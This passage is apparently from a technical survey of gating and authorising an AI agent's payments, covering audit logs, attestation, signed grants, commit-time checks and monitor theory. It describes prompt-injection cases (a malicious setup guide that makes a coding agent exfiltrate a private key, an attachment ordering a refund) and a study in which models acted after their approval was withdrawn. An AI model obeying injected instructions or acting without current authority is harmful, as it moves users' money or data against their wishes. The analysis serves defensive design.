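The guarantees cover only the first of two levels of adversary. A Level 1 adversary is an agent that can only submit actions to the kernel. A Level 2 adversary has root access, meaning full administrative control of the computer, and could stop the kernel, edit its files and rebuild the log.

They take the form of five invariants, which are properties that should hold at every moment:

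- Append-only: the kernel adds entries to the end of the log and never changes or removes earlier ones.
- Completeness: every action that passes the permission check and has enough budget gets an entry.
- Integrity: the log's current summary hash, which comes from a hash tree, matches its contents.
- Boundary enforcement: an action outside the agent's permissions is not committed and produces no entry.
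- Energy conservation: no agent's budget falls below zero. "Energy" is an allowance that limits how much an agent can do.

Suppose Maya's assistant has 100 units of energy and runs a command that pays the stationer £120. The command produces 1,024 bytes of output. PunkGo charges 25 units for a command, plus one for every full 256 bytes of output. The action then goes through seven steps:

1. Validate: the kernel checks that the assistant is active and may perform this type of action on this target.
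2. Quote: it calculates the cost, 25 + 4 = 29 units.
3. Reserve: it sets 29 units aside.
4. Validate payload: it checks that the submission has the required fields in the right format.
5. Settle: it deducts the 29 units, leaving 71.
6. Append: it writes the entry and updates the hash tree.
7. Receipt: it returns the entry's identifier, position and hash.

After three such payments only 13 units remain, so the kernel rejects a fourth at step 3.

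The permission rules match an action's type and target. Maya could therefore require approval for every payment, but she could not single out those above £200 or set a daily cap in pounds.

The paper's account of how commands run has a more serious problem. The agent, not the kernel, runs each command and then submits a report with the exit code and hashes of the input and output. The kernel checks the format of this report, but not whether it is true. The same applies to changes the agent makes to files. Since the exit code exists only once the command has finished, a payment has normally gone through before the kernel can refuse it or hold it for Maya's approval.

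Boundary enforcement therefore keeps forbidden payments out of the log but doesn't prevent them. Suppose the assistant pays a forbidden payee and reports it truthfully. The kernel rejects the report at step 1 and writes nothing. All five invariants still hold, including completeness, which covers only actions that passed the permission and budget checks. Yet the log has no record of the payment Maya most needs to know about. Payments that the assistant never reports are also missing from the log.

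The paper defends not logging refused actions by arguing that each attempt uses energy, so an agent cannot probe its limits for long. But in the pipeline it describes, a rejection at step 1 comes before the kernel calculates any energy use, so those attempts use none. The paper does mention logging refusals as an optional extension.

PunkGo therefore doesn't provide the authorisation or recording that Maya needs. It does keep a tamper-evident account of what the agent claimed, when, and under which permission, which could help in a later dispute. To stop payments, it would need a gate that carries out the payments itself and a sandbox that blocks the agent's other ways of making them. The paper leaves isolation to the agent's side and lists sample sandboxes as future work.

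The paper's tests are consistent with this reading. In the completeness test, the kernel recorded all 15 permitted actions and left no entries for five forbidden ones, which the paper counts as correct. In another test, an entry edited directly in storage no longer matched the original summary hash. But an owner with root access could rebuild the whole log, so Maya's copy would prove little to her bank unless an outsider held an earlier hash.

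The median time per action was about 0.7 milliseconds for observations and 1.3 milliseconds for the other types, over 200 trials of each on a desktop computer. These times exclude running the command, but they suggest that speed is not the obstacle. The arguments for the invariants are proof sketches, which no computer has checked, and they depend on the kernel's code being correct.

### When a company runs the mediator

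PunkGo is designed for users who run their own mediator, and Hempel and colleagues likewise assume that the principal is also the operator. Maya buys her assistant from a company, so the company has root access to the mediator. This makes the company the Level 2 adversary that PunkGo excludes, and the company might have to refund her.

Errico discusses a version of this arrangement in which the vendor lets customers add their own rules. The vendor's software calls the customer's rule-checking service before each action and must wait for the answer. The customer can choose to have the action refused if the service doesn't reply. Maya would then control the rules, but the vendor would still control whether its software requests the decision and follows it. Errico calls this a significant trust assumption that the other placements do not require.

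Maya can avoid some of this trust. The signed grants and orders from the previous section let an auditor assign blame even if the mediator is corrupt. The bank could also verify her signed grant before paying, which would add a second check, outside the company's control. But this would protect only payments, so every other service the assistant uses would need a similar check.

### What trusted hardware adds

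Trusted hardware offers a more general approach. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected region that even the computer's operating system cannot read or change. Phones already use such regions to protect fingerprints and keys, as *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes. Remote attestation lets Maya's phone check which program is inside:

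1. The company loads the mediator into an enclave, and the hardware computes a measurement, which is a hash of the exact program loaded.
2. Maya's phone sends a fresh random number, so that the company cannot replay an old answer.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and the enclave's key for the connection. The signature traces back to the processor's manufacturer.
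4. The phone checks the signature and the random number, and compares the measurement with the one it expects.

If the check didn't include the connection's key, the company could show Maya a genuine enclave but send her messages to a different program. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, published a general architecture for such checks in 2023. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) applies that architecture to evidence about agents' actions.

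Attestation could also keep the company from bypassing the mediator. Suppose the mediator creates its signing key inside the enclave and never releases it, and the bank accepts only orders signed with that key. The company could then no longer sign a payment order with other software, even with root access. Maya would instead be trusting the processor's manufacturer, the code in the enclave and the software on her phone that checks the report. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of the evidence also depends on an up-to-date list of approved measurements.

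None of this shows that the code is right. If a programmer typed 5,000 for the daily cap instead of 500, the measurement would still match the faulty program. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) therefore requires audited source code that builds reproducibly, meaning that anyone who compiles it gets the same program and hash.

Companies may not want to publish their source code. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests that a language model inside an enclave could inspect the secret code and score it. Maya would then have to trust a fallible model's assessment of the gate, even though the gate was supposed to remove the need for that kind of trust.

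A correct program can also receive bad input. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) goes beyond code identity by attesting whether an agent's observed actions stayed within limits derived from its authorised job, though someone still has to set those limits correctly.

The company also keeps control of the enclave's power, network and disk. It could delay Maya's revocation message, or restart the mediator from an old copy of its data in which the stationer's total for the day is still zero. The mediator's code has to guard against both, and Maya's phone cannot verify from the measurement alone that it does.

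## Tying each action to authority the person gave

A gate that nobody can bypass still needs something to compare each payment with. Maya's sentence, "Pay the stationery supplier's invoices as they come in," has no cap, end date or approval rule, and the operator could change the stored sentence later. A signed grant solves both problems if the gate checks it at the right moment and Maya's signature covers the details she cares about.

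### From a sentence to a signed grant

Software first has to turn Maya's wishes into fields that the gate can check. A language model can draft the fields, but Maya has to read and correct the draft before her phone signs it. Her grant might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Principal | Maya, identified by her public key |
| Agent | her invoice assistant, identified by its own public key |
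| Scope | payments from her business account |
| Limits | £500 a day to any one payee; her approval for any payment above £200 |
| Validity | until 31 December, unless she revokes it sooner |
| Signature | made with the private key in her phone |

When the assistant proposes the £450 payment, the gate goes through these steps:

1. It checks the signature on the grant against Maya's public key.
2. It checks that the request comes from the agent named in the grant.
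3. It checks the date, and that Maya has not revoked the grant.
4. It checks that the action is a payment from the business account and that T + p is at most 500. Here T is 0 and p is 450.
5. Because p is above 200, it looks for a separate signed approval of this payment that nobody has used before.
6. It marks the approval as used, writes an entry that names the grant, and sends the order to the bank.

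### Grants that outsiders can check

A bank also has reason to ask who is behind a payment order. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) defines authenticated delegation as instructing an AI system in a way that lets third parties verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has the permissions it needs. The paper's proposed credential contains the agent's identity and properties, its permissions, information about the user, and signatures. It extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing protocols that let people give an app access to their calendar, for example.

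South and colleagues give the example of an agent that buys a flight. The user could paste a card number into the agent's instructions and ask it to keep to a budget, but then keeping to the budget depends on the model. With a delegation credential, the booking service stores the card and enforces an explicit spending limit.

These protocols mostly protect services from agents. Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, objects that they take for granted that the operator passes on the user's wishes faithfully. Maya can't assume this, since the operator is a party she may need to claim a refund from. Nelson therefore proposes a delegation receipt, which the user signs before the agent does anything:

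1. The operator shows Maya its instructions to the agent, along with the proposed scope, prohibitions and time window.
2. Maya reviews them, and her private key signs a receipt that includes a hash of the operator's instructions.
3. An append-only log stores the receipt and returns a timestamp and a proof that the receipt is in the log.
4. The agent may start only after that proof arrives.

The June 2026 version also lets Maya mark a high-stakes receipt so that verifiers must refuse it if they cannot check online whether it has been revoked.

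The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that an individual submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and is not a standard. Such drafts expire after at most six months and, according to their standard notice, should be cited only as "work in progress". Nelson's company, Authproof, offers a service that implements the protocol.

The draft claims that the public log is enough to prove any departure by the operator from its instructions. This seems too strong. The log contains the hash of the instructions Maya saw, but an auditor also needs evidence from outside the log, such as attestation, to show which instructions the operator really gave the agent. The receipt also fits Maya's limits poorly, because its required scope fields list operations and resources but not amounts. If the operator put her daily cap in the optional metadata, a verifier that did not recognise the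 entry would have to ignore it.

In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which covers purchases, signed grants are called mandates. An open mandate sets the constraints within which an agent may buy something while the user is away, like Maya's standing grant. A closed payment mandate authorises the payment for one checkout, like her approval of the £450. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the provider of the payment credential, the payment network and the merchant's payment processor verify the mandate. A corrupt mediator therefore could not approve the payment on its own.

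When the user is away, the merchant signs the checkout, and the agent picks an open mandate whose constraints the checkout meets. AP2 requires the shopping agent not to double-spend. A hijacked agent could ignore this rule, so Maya would also want someone outside the agent to track what has been spent under each mandate.

### Handing part of a grant to another agent

Maya's assistant may pass some of its work to other agents, such as one that deals only with the stationer. Attenuation means that a sub-agent's grant must be a subset of its parent's. If A₀ is the set of actions Maya allowed and Aₖ is the set that the agent after k handoffs may take, then

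Aₖ₊₁ ⊆ Aₖ

at every handoff. The assistant could give a sub-agent the right to pay the stationer up to £200 a day until Friday. It could not give it a £600 cap, because Maya never allowed that.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026), a book in preprint, works through an attack on a fictional complaints office. An attachment contains an instruction to refund 5,000 rupees. The instruction passes from agent to agent until one agent requests the refund tool and a right to pay for the next. At each handoff, the software grants only the requested rights that the delegating agent itself holds. This agent has no right to pay, so the next one receives only the right to update the complaint's status, and the software blocks the refund without having to recognise the attack.

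Attenuation alone doesn't keep total spending within Maya's limit. If the assistant gave two sub-agents a £500 cap each for the same payee, each grant would be a subset of Maya's, but the sub-agents could together pay £1,000. The gate therefore has to count every payment against Maya's original grant. Darapaneni and colleagues also want spending limits to apply to the total across all agents.

The book also estimates how much attenuation helps in a long chain. At each handoff, the request exceeds the delegating agent's authority with probability ε. Attenuation refuses such a request with probability d. A gate at the final action refuses one that got through with probability q. The example uses ε = 0.08, d = 0.95 and q = 0.90:

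| Controls | Probability of an unauthorised action after k handoffs | k = 1 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority: no check on handoffs | 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ | 8.0% | 48.7% |
| Attenuation | 1 − (1 − ε(1 − d))ᵏ | 0.4% | 3.16% |
| Attenuation and a gate | (1 − q) × the line above | 0.04% | 0.32% |

Darapaneni and colleagues chose the three probabilities rather than measuring them in real agents, and they call the result illustrative. They simulated 20,000 tasks for each chain length, but the simulation used the same assumptions, so it confirms only the algebra. The formula treats handoffs as independent, which is wrong if one attacker controls the input to the whole chain. It is also unclear why d should be 0.95. Software that takes the intersection at every handoff refuses every excessive request, so the missing 5% must represent handoffs that escape the check.

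The model also leaves out a larger problem, which is that agents can gradually reinterpret a task without asking for new rights. The book assumes a rate of reinterpretation that adds up to 34% over eight handoffs, and neither control reduces it.

Current products often don't narrow authority at all when a main agent starts a sub-agent. In the preprint *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) scored three coding agents by how many of 599 listed outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project, each could bring about. They gave less credit for an outcome if someone else also had to take part. In Codex and OpenCode, sub-agents scored the same as the main agent. Google's Gemini CLI gave some sub-agents less authority. In its default mode, the main agent and a general-purpose sub-agent both scored 0.527, while a specialised investigator scored 0.115.

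A child agent with an exact copy of its parent's grant satisfies the subset rule, but it gives an attacker another agent to hijack. OpenCode's planning mode breaks the rule for individual tools. Its main agent can't use the built-in file editor, but it can start another agent that can. This doesn't expand what the system as a whole can do, because the main agent could already change the same files through the command line.

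### Grants that go stale before the effect

Suppose Maya approves the £450 payment at noon and the gate releases it, but the order waits in a queue. She revokes her approval at 12:01, and the bank pays at 12:02. The signature is genuine and the payment matches what she approved, but she no longer allows it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorisation (CTA). It requires a complete, current justification at the moment when the effect becomes permanent. A justification has up to five parts:

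- Grant: an approval of this exact effect that is still live.
- Premises: facts the approval relied on, such as the version of the invoice.
- Dependencies: steps that must come first, such as a review by Maya's accountant.
- Binding: proof that the order about to go out is the one the grant describes.
- Eligibility: evidence that nobody has cancelled the agent or branch of work making the request.

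Every policy must require a grant and a binding, while the other parts depend on the application. Let x be the current state of the world together with the exact effect, and let C be the set of justifications on offer. Then

CTA(x, C) ⇔ there is a J in C such that Valid(x, J)

Valid(x, J) means that J contains every required part, that a trusted party issued each part, and that each part holds in x and belongs to J.

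The last condition matters when approvals overlap. Maya might approve version 1 of an invoice, then approve version 2, then revoke only the second approval because she forgot about the first. A gate that checked each part separately would find a live approval, for version 1, and a genuine statement that version 2 is current. It would then pay version 2, even though Maya had revoked her approval of it.

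The main theorem shows that CTA held at the moment of every effect logged during a run, provided that the log starts empty, no write bypasses the final check, and the check and the write happen in one indivisible step. This is because the final step searches for a valid justification in the current state and writes nothing if it finds none. Santos-Grueiro checked the proof with the software tool Lean, but the proof covers a model of the system, not the Python code that implements it. A policy that leaves out a relevant fact can still let a forbidden effect through.

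Maya's approvals are in the mediator and her money is at the bank, so no single step can check one and move the other. Santos-Grueiro uses reservations for such cases. The mediator issues a reservation that covers one exact payment and expires after a time τ. The bank uses up the reservation in the same step that moves the money, so it works only once. If each party's clock is within ε of the true time, the payment happens at most τ + 2ε after the mediator issued the reservation. If τ is 10 seconds and ε is 1 second, this limit is 12 seconds.

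If Maya revokes her approval after the mediator issues a reservation, the reservation remains valid, so the delay d in her revocation guarantee must also include those 12 seconds.

Limiting a credential to one use also helps because agents work quickly. If a credential still works for a minute after it is revoked, an agent that makes ten payments a second could make 600 in that time. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites a proof by Parakhin that the harm from time-limited credentials grows with the agent's speed, whereas a limit on the number of uses caps the harm at any speed.

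### Whether models notice a lost approval

A careful model might notice that an approval has lapsed and stop by itself. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 made-up tasks. The instructions said that the model could make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the test software withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. Some runs gave the model no signal, some gave it a notice, and some gave it a tool for querying the approval's status. With no gate to stop them, the models completed this many of 36 runs without authority:

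| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. The notice helped every model, but the status tool made a large difference only for GPT, which used it in 34 of 36 runs. The other models used it in at most half of theirs.

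Even a perfectly attentive model can't catch a change in facts or permissions that comes after its last turn. Santos-Grueiro tested this with LangChain, a software framework for agents that can pause for human approval and then carry out the action without checking again. When the facts or permissions changed during the pause, LangChain carried out all 28 writes without authority, while a version with that check added refused all 28.

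Ordinary task success scores can miss this kind of failure. On three tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents, four of the models made changes when they no longer had the customer's permission. The official scorer gave them full credit because it checks only the final database.

With the final check in place, no unauthorised change went through in the 18-task study. This result was guaranteed because the test judged changes by the same rule that the check enforced. The check added less than 1 millisecond on average in a process that took about 50 milliseconds, which is a more informative result.

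Strict checks can also block legitimate work. When 16 processes tried to update one record at the same time, only one succeeded, because its update changed the record's version and the other approvals were tied to the old version. If Maya's approval depended on her exact bank balance, any other payment would invalidate it. The policy should include only the facts that matter to her decision.

### What a signed approval proves

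Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, a single-author preprint, gives a cryptographic theorem about approvals. It concerns an agent that monitoring software has halted and that only an authorised person may restart. An Accountability Proof Block (APB) records that person's decision:

APB = (Eₛ, Dₕ, σₕ)

Eₛ is the system's evidence about the halt. Dₕ contains the person's identity, their decision, its scope and their reasons. σₕ is the person's signature over Eₛ and Dₕ. A registry lists the public keys of everyone allowed to decide.

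According to the theorem, an attacker who can read and change everything in the agent's running software, but has none of the registered people's private keys, has only a negligible chance of producing a valid block in any of their names. A valid block needs the person's signature on its contents, and forging that signature without the key would require breaking the Ed25519 signature scheme, which cryptographers consider infeasible.

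The attacker must also be unable to edit the registry, or he could list his own key under Maya's name. If the operator runs Maya's mediator, the bank or another outsider should therefore keep a copy of her public key.

Fernandez tried nine kinds of attack, such as changing a field, replacing the signature or reusing an old block, on 200 blocks each. The software detected all 1,800. This is evidence that the code checks signatures correctly, but it doesn't show that people make considered decisions. In a separate test, a script made the decisions in place of a person. Under its default settings, it approved every restart request, and its blocks were as valid as a careful person's would have been.

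A valid signature doesn't prove that Maya saw the whole action. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about flaws, since fixed, that let three agent products act outside the user's approval. In 12 of them, nothing had changed between the approval and the action. For example, the AI agent OpenClaw showed users a command without some of its arguments. The collection can't show how common such flaws are, and 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw.

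AP2 addresses this with a "Trusted Surface", a screen that the other parties trust to obtain informed consent before it creates a signed mandate. The software behind that screen is then part of the trusted base. Nelson's protocol has a similar dependency. In one procedure, the user reads a plain-language summary but signs a scope that must not contain natural language, so she has to trust the software that wrote the summary.

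Maya may also misunderstand an accurate screen. She could read every digit of an account number without knowing whose account it is, and no signature scheme can detect that.

Finally, someone else may have used Maya's key. Fernandez excludes stolen keys from the guarantee, so a block signed by a thief would count as the owner's decision. Nelson recommends keeping keys in secure hardware but doesn't require it. Fernandez describes blocks that need signatures from k different people, which an attacker with fewer than k keys cannot forge. Maya could require her accountant's signature as well as her own on large payments. The second signature would protect her if she lost her phone, but not if they both relied on the same altered invoice.

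### The £450 approval with and without the account number

Suppose Maya's phone signs only the supplier's name and the amount. The gate checks that both match the order and releases the payment, whatever account number the order contains. The fraudster could have changed the number on the invoice before Maya saw it, or a dishonest employee of the operator could have changed it after she approved the payment. Her signed approval is the same in both cases, so the auditor can't use it to tell them apart. Following the earlier procedure, the auditor finds a signed grant that matches the payment and rejects Maya's complaint, even if the operator's employee stole the money.

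Omitting the account number from Maya's grant breaks the guarantee of no false blame. The earlier proof relied on an honest Maya never disputing a payment that her grant covers, but a grant without an account number covers payments that she would honestly dispute.

If her phone signs the account number too, the gate can detect any later change to it. An operator that sent the altered order anyway would have no approval for that account to show the auditor, who would then name the operator. But if the invoice was already false when Maya saw it, her phone shows the fraudster's number and she signs that:

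| When the number changes | Maya signs name and amount | Maya signs the account number too |
|---|---|---|
| Before she approves | fraudster gets £450; auditor rejects her complaint | fraudster gets £450; auditor rejects her complaint |
| After she approves | thief gets £450; auditor wrongly rejects her complaint | gate refuses; if the operator pays anyway, auditor names the operator |

To stop the fraud in the first row, someone has to check the account number against a source the fraudster doesn't control. The gate could hold any payment to an account the supplier has not used before, and Maya could phone the supplier on a number she already has.

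The supplier could also sign its payment details. If the gate already had the supplier's genuine public key and accepted only signed invoices, it could reject the altered invoice before asking Maya to approve it. UCP, a commerce protocol that carries AP2 mandates, does something similar for online purchases. Its checkout mandate must contain the full checkout, including the merchant's authorisation, so the signature on the mandate also covers the merchant's signature.

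## Enforcing rules that software can check exactly

Some of Maya's rules depend only on amounts, payees, dates and earlier events. Software can check these rules exactly in every case, whereas a rule such as "send nobody private data" needs a classifier, which can make mistakes. Some exact rules still can't be enforced, because they depend on events that have not happened yet when the gate has to decide, and a payment is hard to take back.

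### Two requirements for a gate

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a single-author preprint, sets two requirements for a gate. A gate is sound if the effects it releases never break the rule, whatever the model proposes. It is transparent if it releases every proposal unchanged when the proposals comply with the rule.

Either requirement is easy to meet alone, since a gate that refuses everything is sound and one that releases everything is transparent. If Maya's gate used a cap of £400 instead of £500, it would still prevent any payee from receiving more than £500 in a day, but it would refuse £450 of invoices that she had allowed.

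Ray's gate bases each decision on the effects released so far, the proposed action, and a fixed set of yes-or-no facts that other software supplies. His results on exact rules assume that those facts are always correct.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor doesn't know what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances, so it must judge each run on its own. It must reject any unfinished run that breaks the rule, even if later steps could have corrected the violation, because the program might end there. It must also reject every bad run after a finite number of steps. Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, so such a monitor can enforce only those.

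Schneider gives the example of a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. A monitor can enforce this rule with a two-state automaton, a simple machine that moves between states as events arrive. The automaton starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file. The second state has no permitted move for a send, so the monitor stops the program if it tries to send a message.

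A rule about information flow is not a safety property. Suppose Maya wants the assistant's emails to reveal nothing about her bank balance. An email that offers payment "next month" might reflect a low balance, or the assistant might write the same sentence to everyone. Someone could tell which only by comparing it with the emails the assistant would have sent if her balance were different. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule, such as banning all emails after the assistant reads the balance.

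Monitors that run together enforce all their safety properties at once. Maya's cap, approval threshold and revocation can therefore be three small checks, and a programmer can verify each one separately.

### Why a gate can enforce safety properties and nothing else

Ray's gate doesn't stop the whole run. It refuses one action, and the assistant can then propose another. This is more convenient for Maya, but according to Ray's Theorem 1 it doesn't get the gate past safety properties. For any rule P that permits at least one run,

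a gate can enforce P ⇔ P is a safety property and the gate can recognise Good(P)

"Enforce" here means that the gate is both sound and transparent. Good(P) is the set of finite histories that have not yet broken the rule P beyond repair. To recognise this set, the gate needs enough memory and the right tests. For example, it must be able to add to enforce a spending cap.

If both conditions hold, the gate is easy to build. It keeps track of the history and refuses exactly those proposals that would take the history outside Good(P). Refusing is always safe in this model because it adds no effect.

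The rule has to be a safety property. Ray's counterexample is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. Suppose the assistant proposes a payment. In one run a confirmation follows, so the run complies and a transparent gate must release the payment. In another run no confirmation ever comes. The gate has the same information in both runs when it decides, so it releases the payment in the second run too, and that run breaks the rule.

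The general proof repeats this argument at every step. If P is not a safety property, some endless run breaks it even though, at each point, the run could still have gone on to comply. When the gate receives that run one proposal at a time, the history so far always matches the beginning of some compliant run, so a transparent gate must release the next action. The gate therefore releases the entire forbidden run.

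A sound and transparent gate must also be able to recognise Good(P), because the histories it lets through without a refusal are exactly those in Good(P).

The proof needs a stronger definition of soundness than the one Ray states. He calls a gate sound if no finite part of the released history has broken the rule beyond repair. No finite history breaks the confirmation rule beyond repair, since a confirmation could still come. A gate that released everything would therefore count as enforcing the rule, which contradicts the theorem. The argument works if soundness means that the complete run obeys the rule, however long it lasts. The two definitions agree for safety properties, so Maya's cap and revocation are unaffected.

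Maya could try to fix the confirmation rule by adding a deadline, such as one week. The rule would then be a safety property because anyone could see a violation when the week ran out. Schneider similarly turns a rule about access to a shared resource into a safety property by changing "nobody waits forever" to "nobody waits longer than a stated maximum."

Even so, the gate could not enforce the deadline, because it cannot make a supplier send a confirmation or stop the week from ending. Schneider notes that some safety properties cannot be enforced by any monitor. Ray's theorem does not cover this case, because every event in his model is a proposal that the gate can refuse. Maya could instead have the gate refuse to release further payments to a supplier who has left an earlier one unconfirmed for more than a week.

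### The daily cap as an automaton

Ray uses almost the same example as Maya's cap, a limit on transfers to any one recipient in a day. The gate keeps the running total T from the earlier proof as a separate counter for each combination of payee and day. Each counter starts at zero, and a refusal leaves it unchanged:

| Proposed payment to the stationer | Counter before | Counter plus payment | Decision | Counter after |
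|---|---|---|---|---|
| £120 | 0 | 120 | release | 120 |
| £180 | 120 | 300 | release | 300 |
| £240 | 300 | 540 | refuse, since 540 > 500 | 300 |

The refused £240 does not count against later payments, so the gate would still release another £200 to the stationer that day. Instead of refusing the £240 invoice, the gate could pay £200 of it. Ray shows that letting a gate substitute one action for another does not increase the range of rules it can enforce, but a part payment might suit Maya better than a refusal.

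The date has to come from a clock that the assistant cannot influence. If the assistant filled in the date, it could label a payment as tomorrow's and start a new counter. With a trusted clock, the gate does not have to reset the counters at midnight, because each day has its own.

Failed payments are harder to handle. Suppose the gate releases £180 but the bank rejects the order. If the gate leaves the £180 in the total, the cap still holds, but the gate may later refuse a payment that Maya allowed. If it subtracts the £180, the cap depends on the failure report being true, since a false report would let the stationer receive more than £500. It is safer to subtract only when the bank has signed the report.

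### Revocation as an automaton

Revocation needs only two states, "active" and "revoked". The gate starts in "active", moves to "revoked" when it receives a signed revocation from Maya, and from then on refuses every proposal under that grant. This automaton has the same structure as Schneider's, with the revocation replacing the file read and the release of an effect replacing the send.

"The gate releases nothing after it receives the revocation" is a safety property. The first release after that point would visibly violate it, and the gate can prevent the violation by refusing the release.

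"The assistant eventually stops" is not a safety property. However many proposals the assistant has made, it might stop before the next one, so no finite record could prove that the operator had broken this promise. The gate also cannot control whether the model keeps producing proposals; it can only prevent them from having effects.

Part of the permitted delay d in Maya's guarantee depends on how quickly the network delivers her message. An operator could avoid this dependence by having Maya's phone send the gate a signed, timestamped "continue" message every few seconds. The gate would refuse all payments if the latest timestamp was more than ten seconds old. If Maya's phone lost its signal, payments would then stop, even if she wanted the assistant to continue.

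If the gate released the £180 payment a second before the revocation arrived, the rule is intact and the stationer keeps the money.

### Checking whether a rule can ever refuse anything

An operator that lets customers write their own rules would want software to warn customers when a rule has no effect. Suppose Maya mistypes a condition, so that the gate refuses a payment only if the day's total is both above £500 and below £50. No total can meet both conditions, so the gate will never refuse a payment under this rule, even though the rule appears to offer protection.

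Ray proves that no program can find every such mistake if rules may use two counters that they can increase, decrease and test for zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so someone could write a rule that refuses an action only if a given program finishes. A checker that worked for every rule would have to determine whether any given program finishes, which is known to be impossible.

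The gate can still enforce such a rule because it only has to work out the next step. However, nobody can always determine in advance whether the rule will ever refuse anything.

The question can always be answered for a simpler class of rules that covers Maya's cap and revocation. In this class, counters only go up, the rule compares them only with fixed numbers, and each payee's counter is independent of the others. Two simplifications make the check possible:

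- Once a total is above £500, it no longer matters by how much, because it can never come back down. In whole pounds, the checker has to consider only 502 cases: the totals from 0 to 500, and "more than 500".
- All payees follow the same rule separately, so if the rule can refuse a payment to anyone, the checker can find this out by examining a single payee.

The memory this check needs grows moderately with the length of the rules, but the time may grow much faster. Ray tested the simplifications with a program that exhaustively compares small cases, such as caps of up to three, but no computer has checked the proof itself.

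Maya's cap would no longer belong to this class if the system subtracted failed payments from her daily total, because the counter could then go down. A designer who wants to keep the automatic check must let failed payments count toward the cap.

### Holding an action until more is known

A monitor can enforce more rules if it doesn't have to decide immediately. *Edit automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses monitors that can stop a program, suppress an action or insert a new one. By suppressing an action and inserting it later, such a monitor can in effect delay it.

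This is enough to enforce the confirmation rule. The edit automaton holds the payment until a confirmation arrives, then releases the payment followed by the confirmation. If no confirmation arrives, it never releases the payment, so the rule is not broken.

However, holding the payment works only if the confirmation can come first. Maya's accountant can confirm that an invoice is genuine while the payment waits, but the stationer cannot confirm that the money has arrived until the bank has sent it, so a payment held for that confirmation would never be sent.

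KAIROS, the system that puts an agent inside a virtual machine, uses this power in practice. Its gate can release an effect, refuse it or defer the decision. Hempel and colleagues explain the benefit of deferring with the example of a coding agent that follows a setup guide from the internet. An attacker wrote the guide, which tells the agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its code. Honest guides contain similar instructions, so a gate that had to decide at once would either block legitimate work or let the attack begin.

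KAIROS instead writes the script to a copy of the files that only the agent can see. When the agent saves its code, the script runs and tries to send the user's private key to the attacker. The gate blocks this, and the system uses the attempt as evidence to discard the script before it reaches the user's real files.

How long KAIROS can hold an effect depends on whether the agent needs a result:

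| Effect | What KAIROS does while it waits |
|---|---|
| Changing a file | applies the change to the agent's private copy |
| Sending a request whose answer the agent can do without | holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply |
| Fetching a web page | cannot hold it, because the agent needs the contents, so decides before sending the request |

If KAIROS held a payment order for Maya, the assistant would receive a stand-in reply saying that the bank had accepted it. The assistant might then email the stationer that the invoice was paid. KAIROS would have to decide on the payment before releasing the email, because the email relies on a reply that isn't yet true.

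The current KAIROS prototype keeps only one group of held effects open at a time. It must decide on that group when another effect needs to be held separately or when the task ends. It therefore cannot wait days for a confirmation, although edit automata could in theory.

A language model decides the deferred cases by default, though a person can do it instead. Either can be wrong, but can release only effects that the policy left open and cannot overturn a refusal. Maya's cap is still enforced exactly if the operator writes it as a rule that refuses payments over the cap.

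Interception adds only a millisecond or two per operation, but deferral requires extra calls to a language model. These calls raised the number of tokens, the units of text that models process, by 17.7% on ordinary tasks and 33.6% under attack. Holding effects can also disrupt the agent's work. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, agents under attack completed 37.1% of tasks with KAIROS, compared with a published figure of 55.5% for an undefended agent. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their utility, while those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

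KAIROS can undo changes to files but cannot remove anything from the agent's conversation with its model. After KAIROS discards a held payment, the conversation still contains the stand-in reply. KAIROS therefore has to send the agent a notice that the payment never happened and rely on the model to take it into account.

Refusing every doubtful effect, rather than holding some, would leave more tasks unfinished. On AgentDojo, the benchmark on which KAIROS reduced successful attacks to 2.7%, a strict version that never deferred anything completed 42.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 85.1% for the full system and 82.7% for an undefended agent. Its rate of successful attacks was about the same as the full system's. However, the strict version also lacked the language model's decisions, so the comparison does not show how much holding alone contributed. Hempel and colleagues also ran each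 configuration only once.

### Simple gates on an airline's booking system

A simple gate that decides at once can sometimes help an agent complete more tasks. The workshop paper *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports such a case with exact gates on the airline part of τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench customer service benchmark. A simulated customer asks an agent to change or cancel bookings, and the agent has a written policy to follow. The booking tools carry out any correctly formatted request, even one the policy forbids. In 78% of the failures with the cheaper of the two models tested, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

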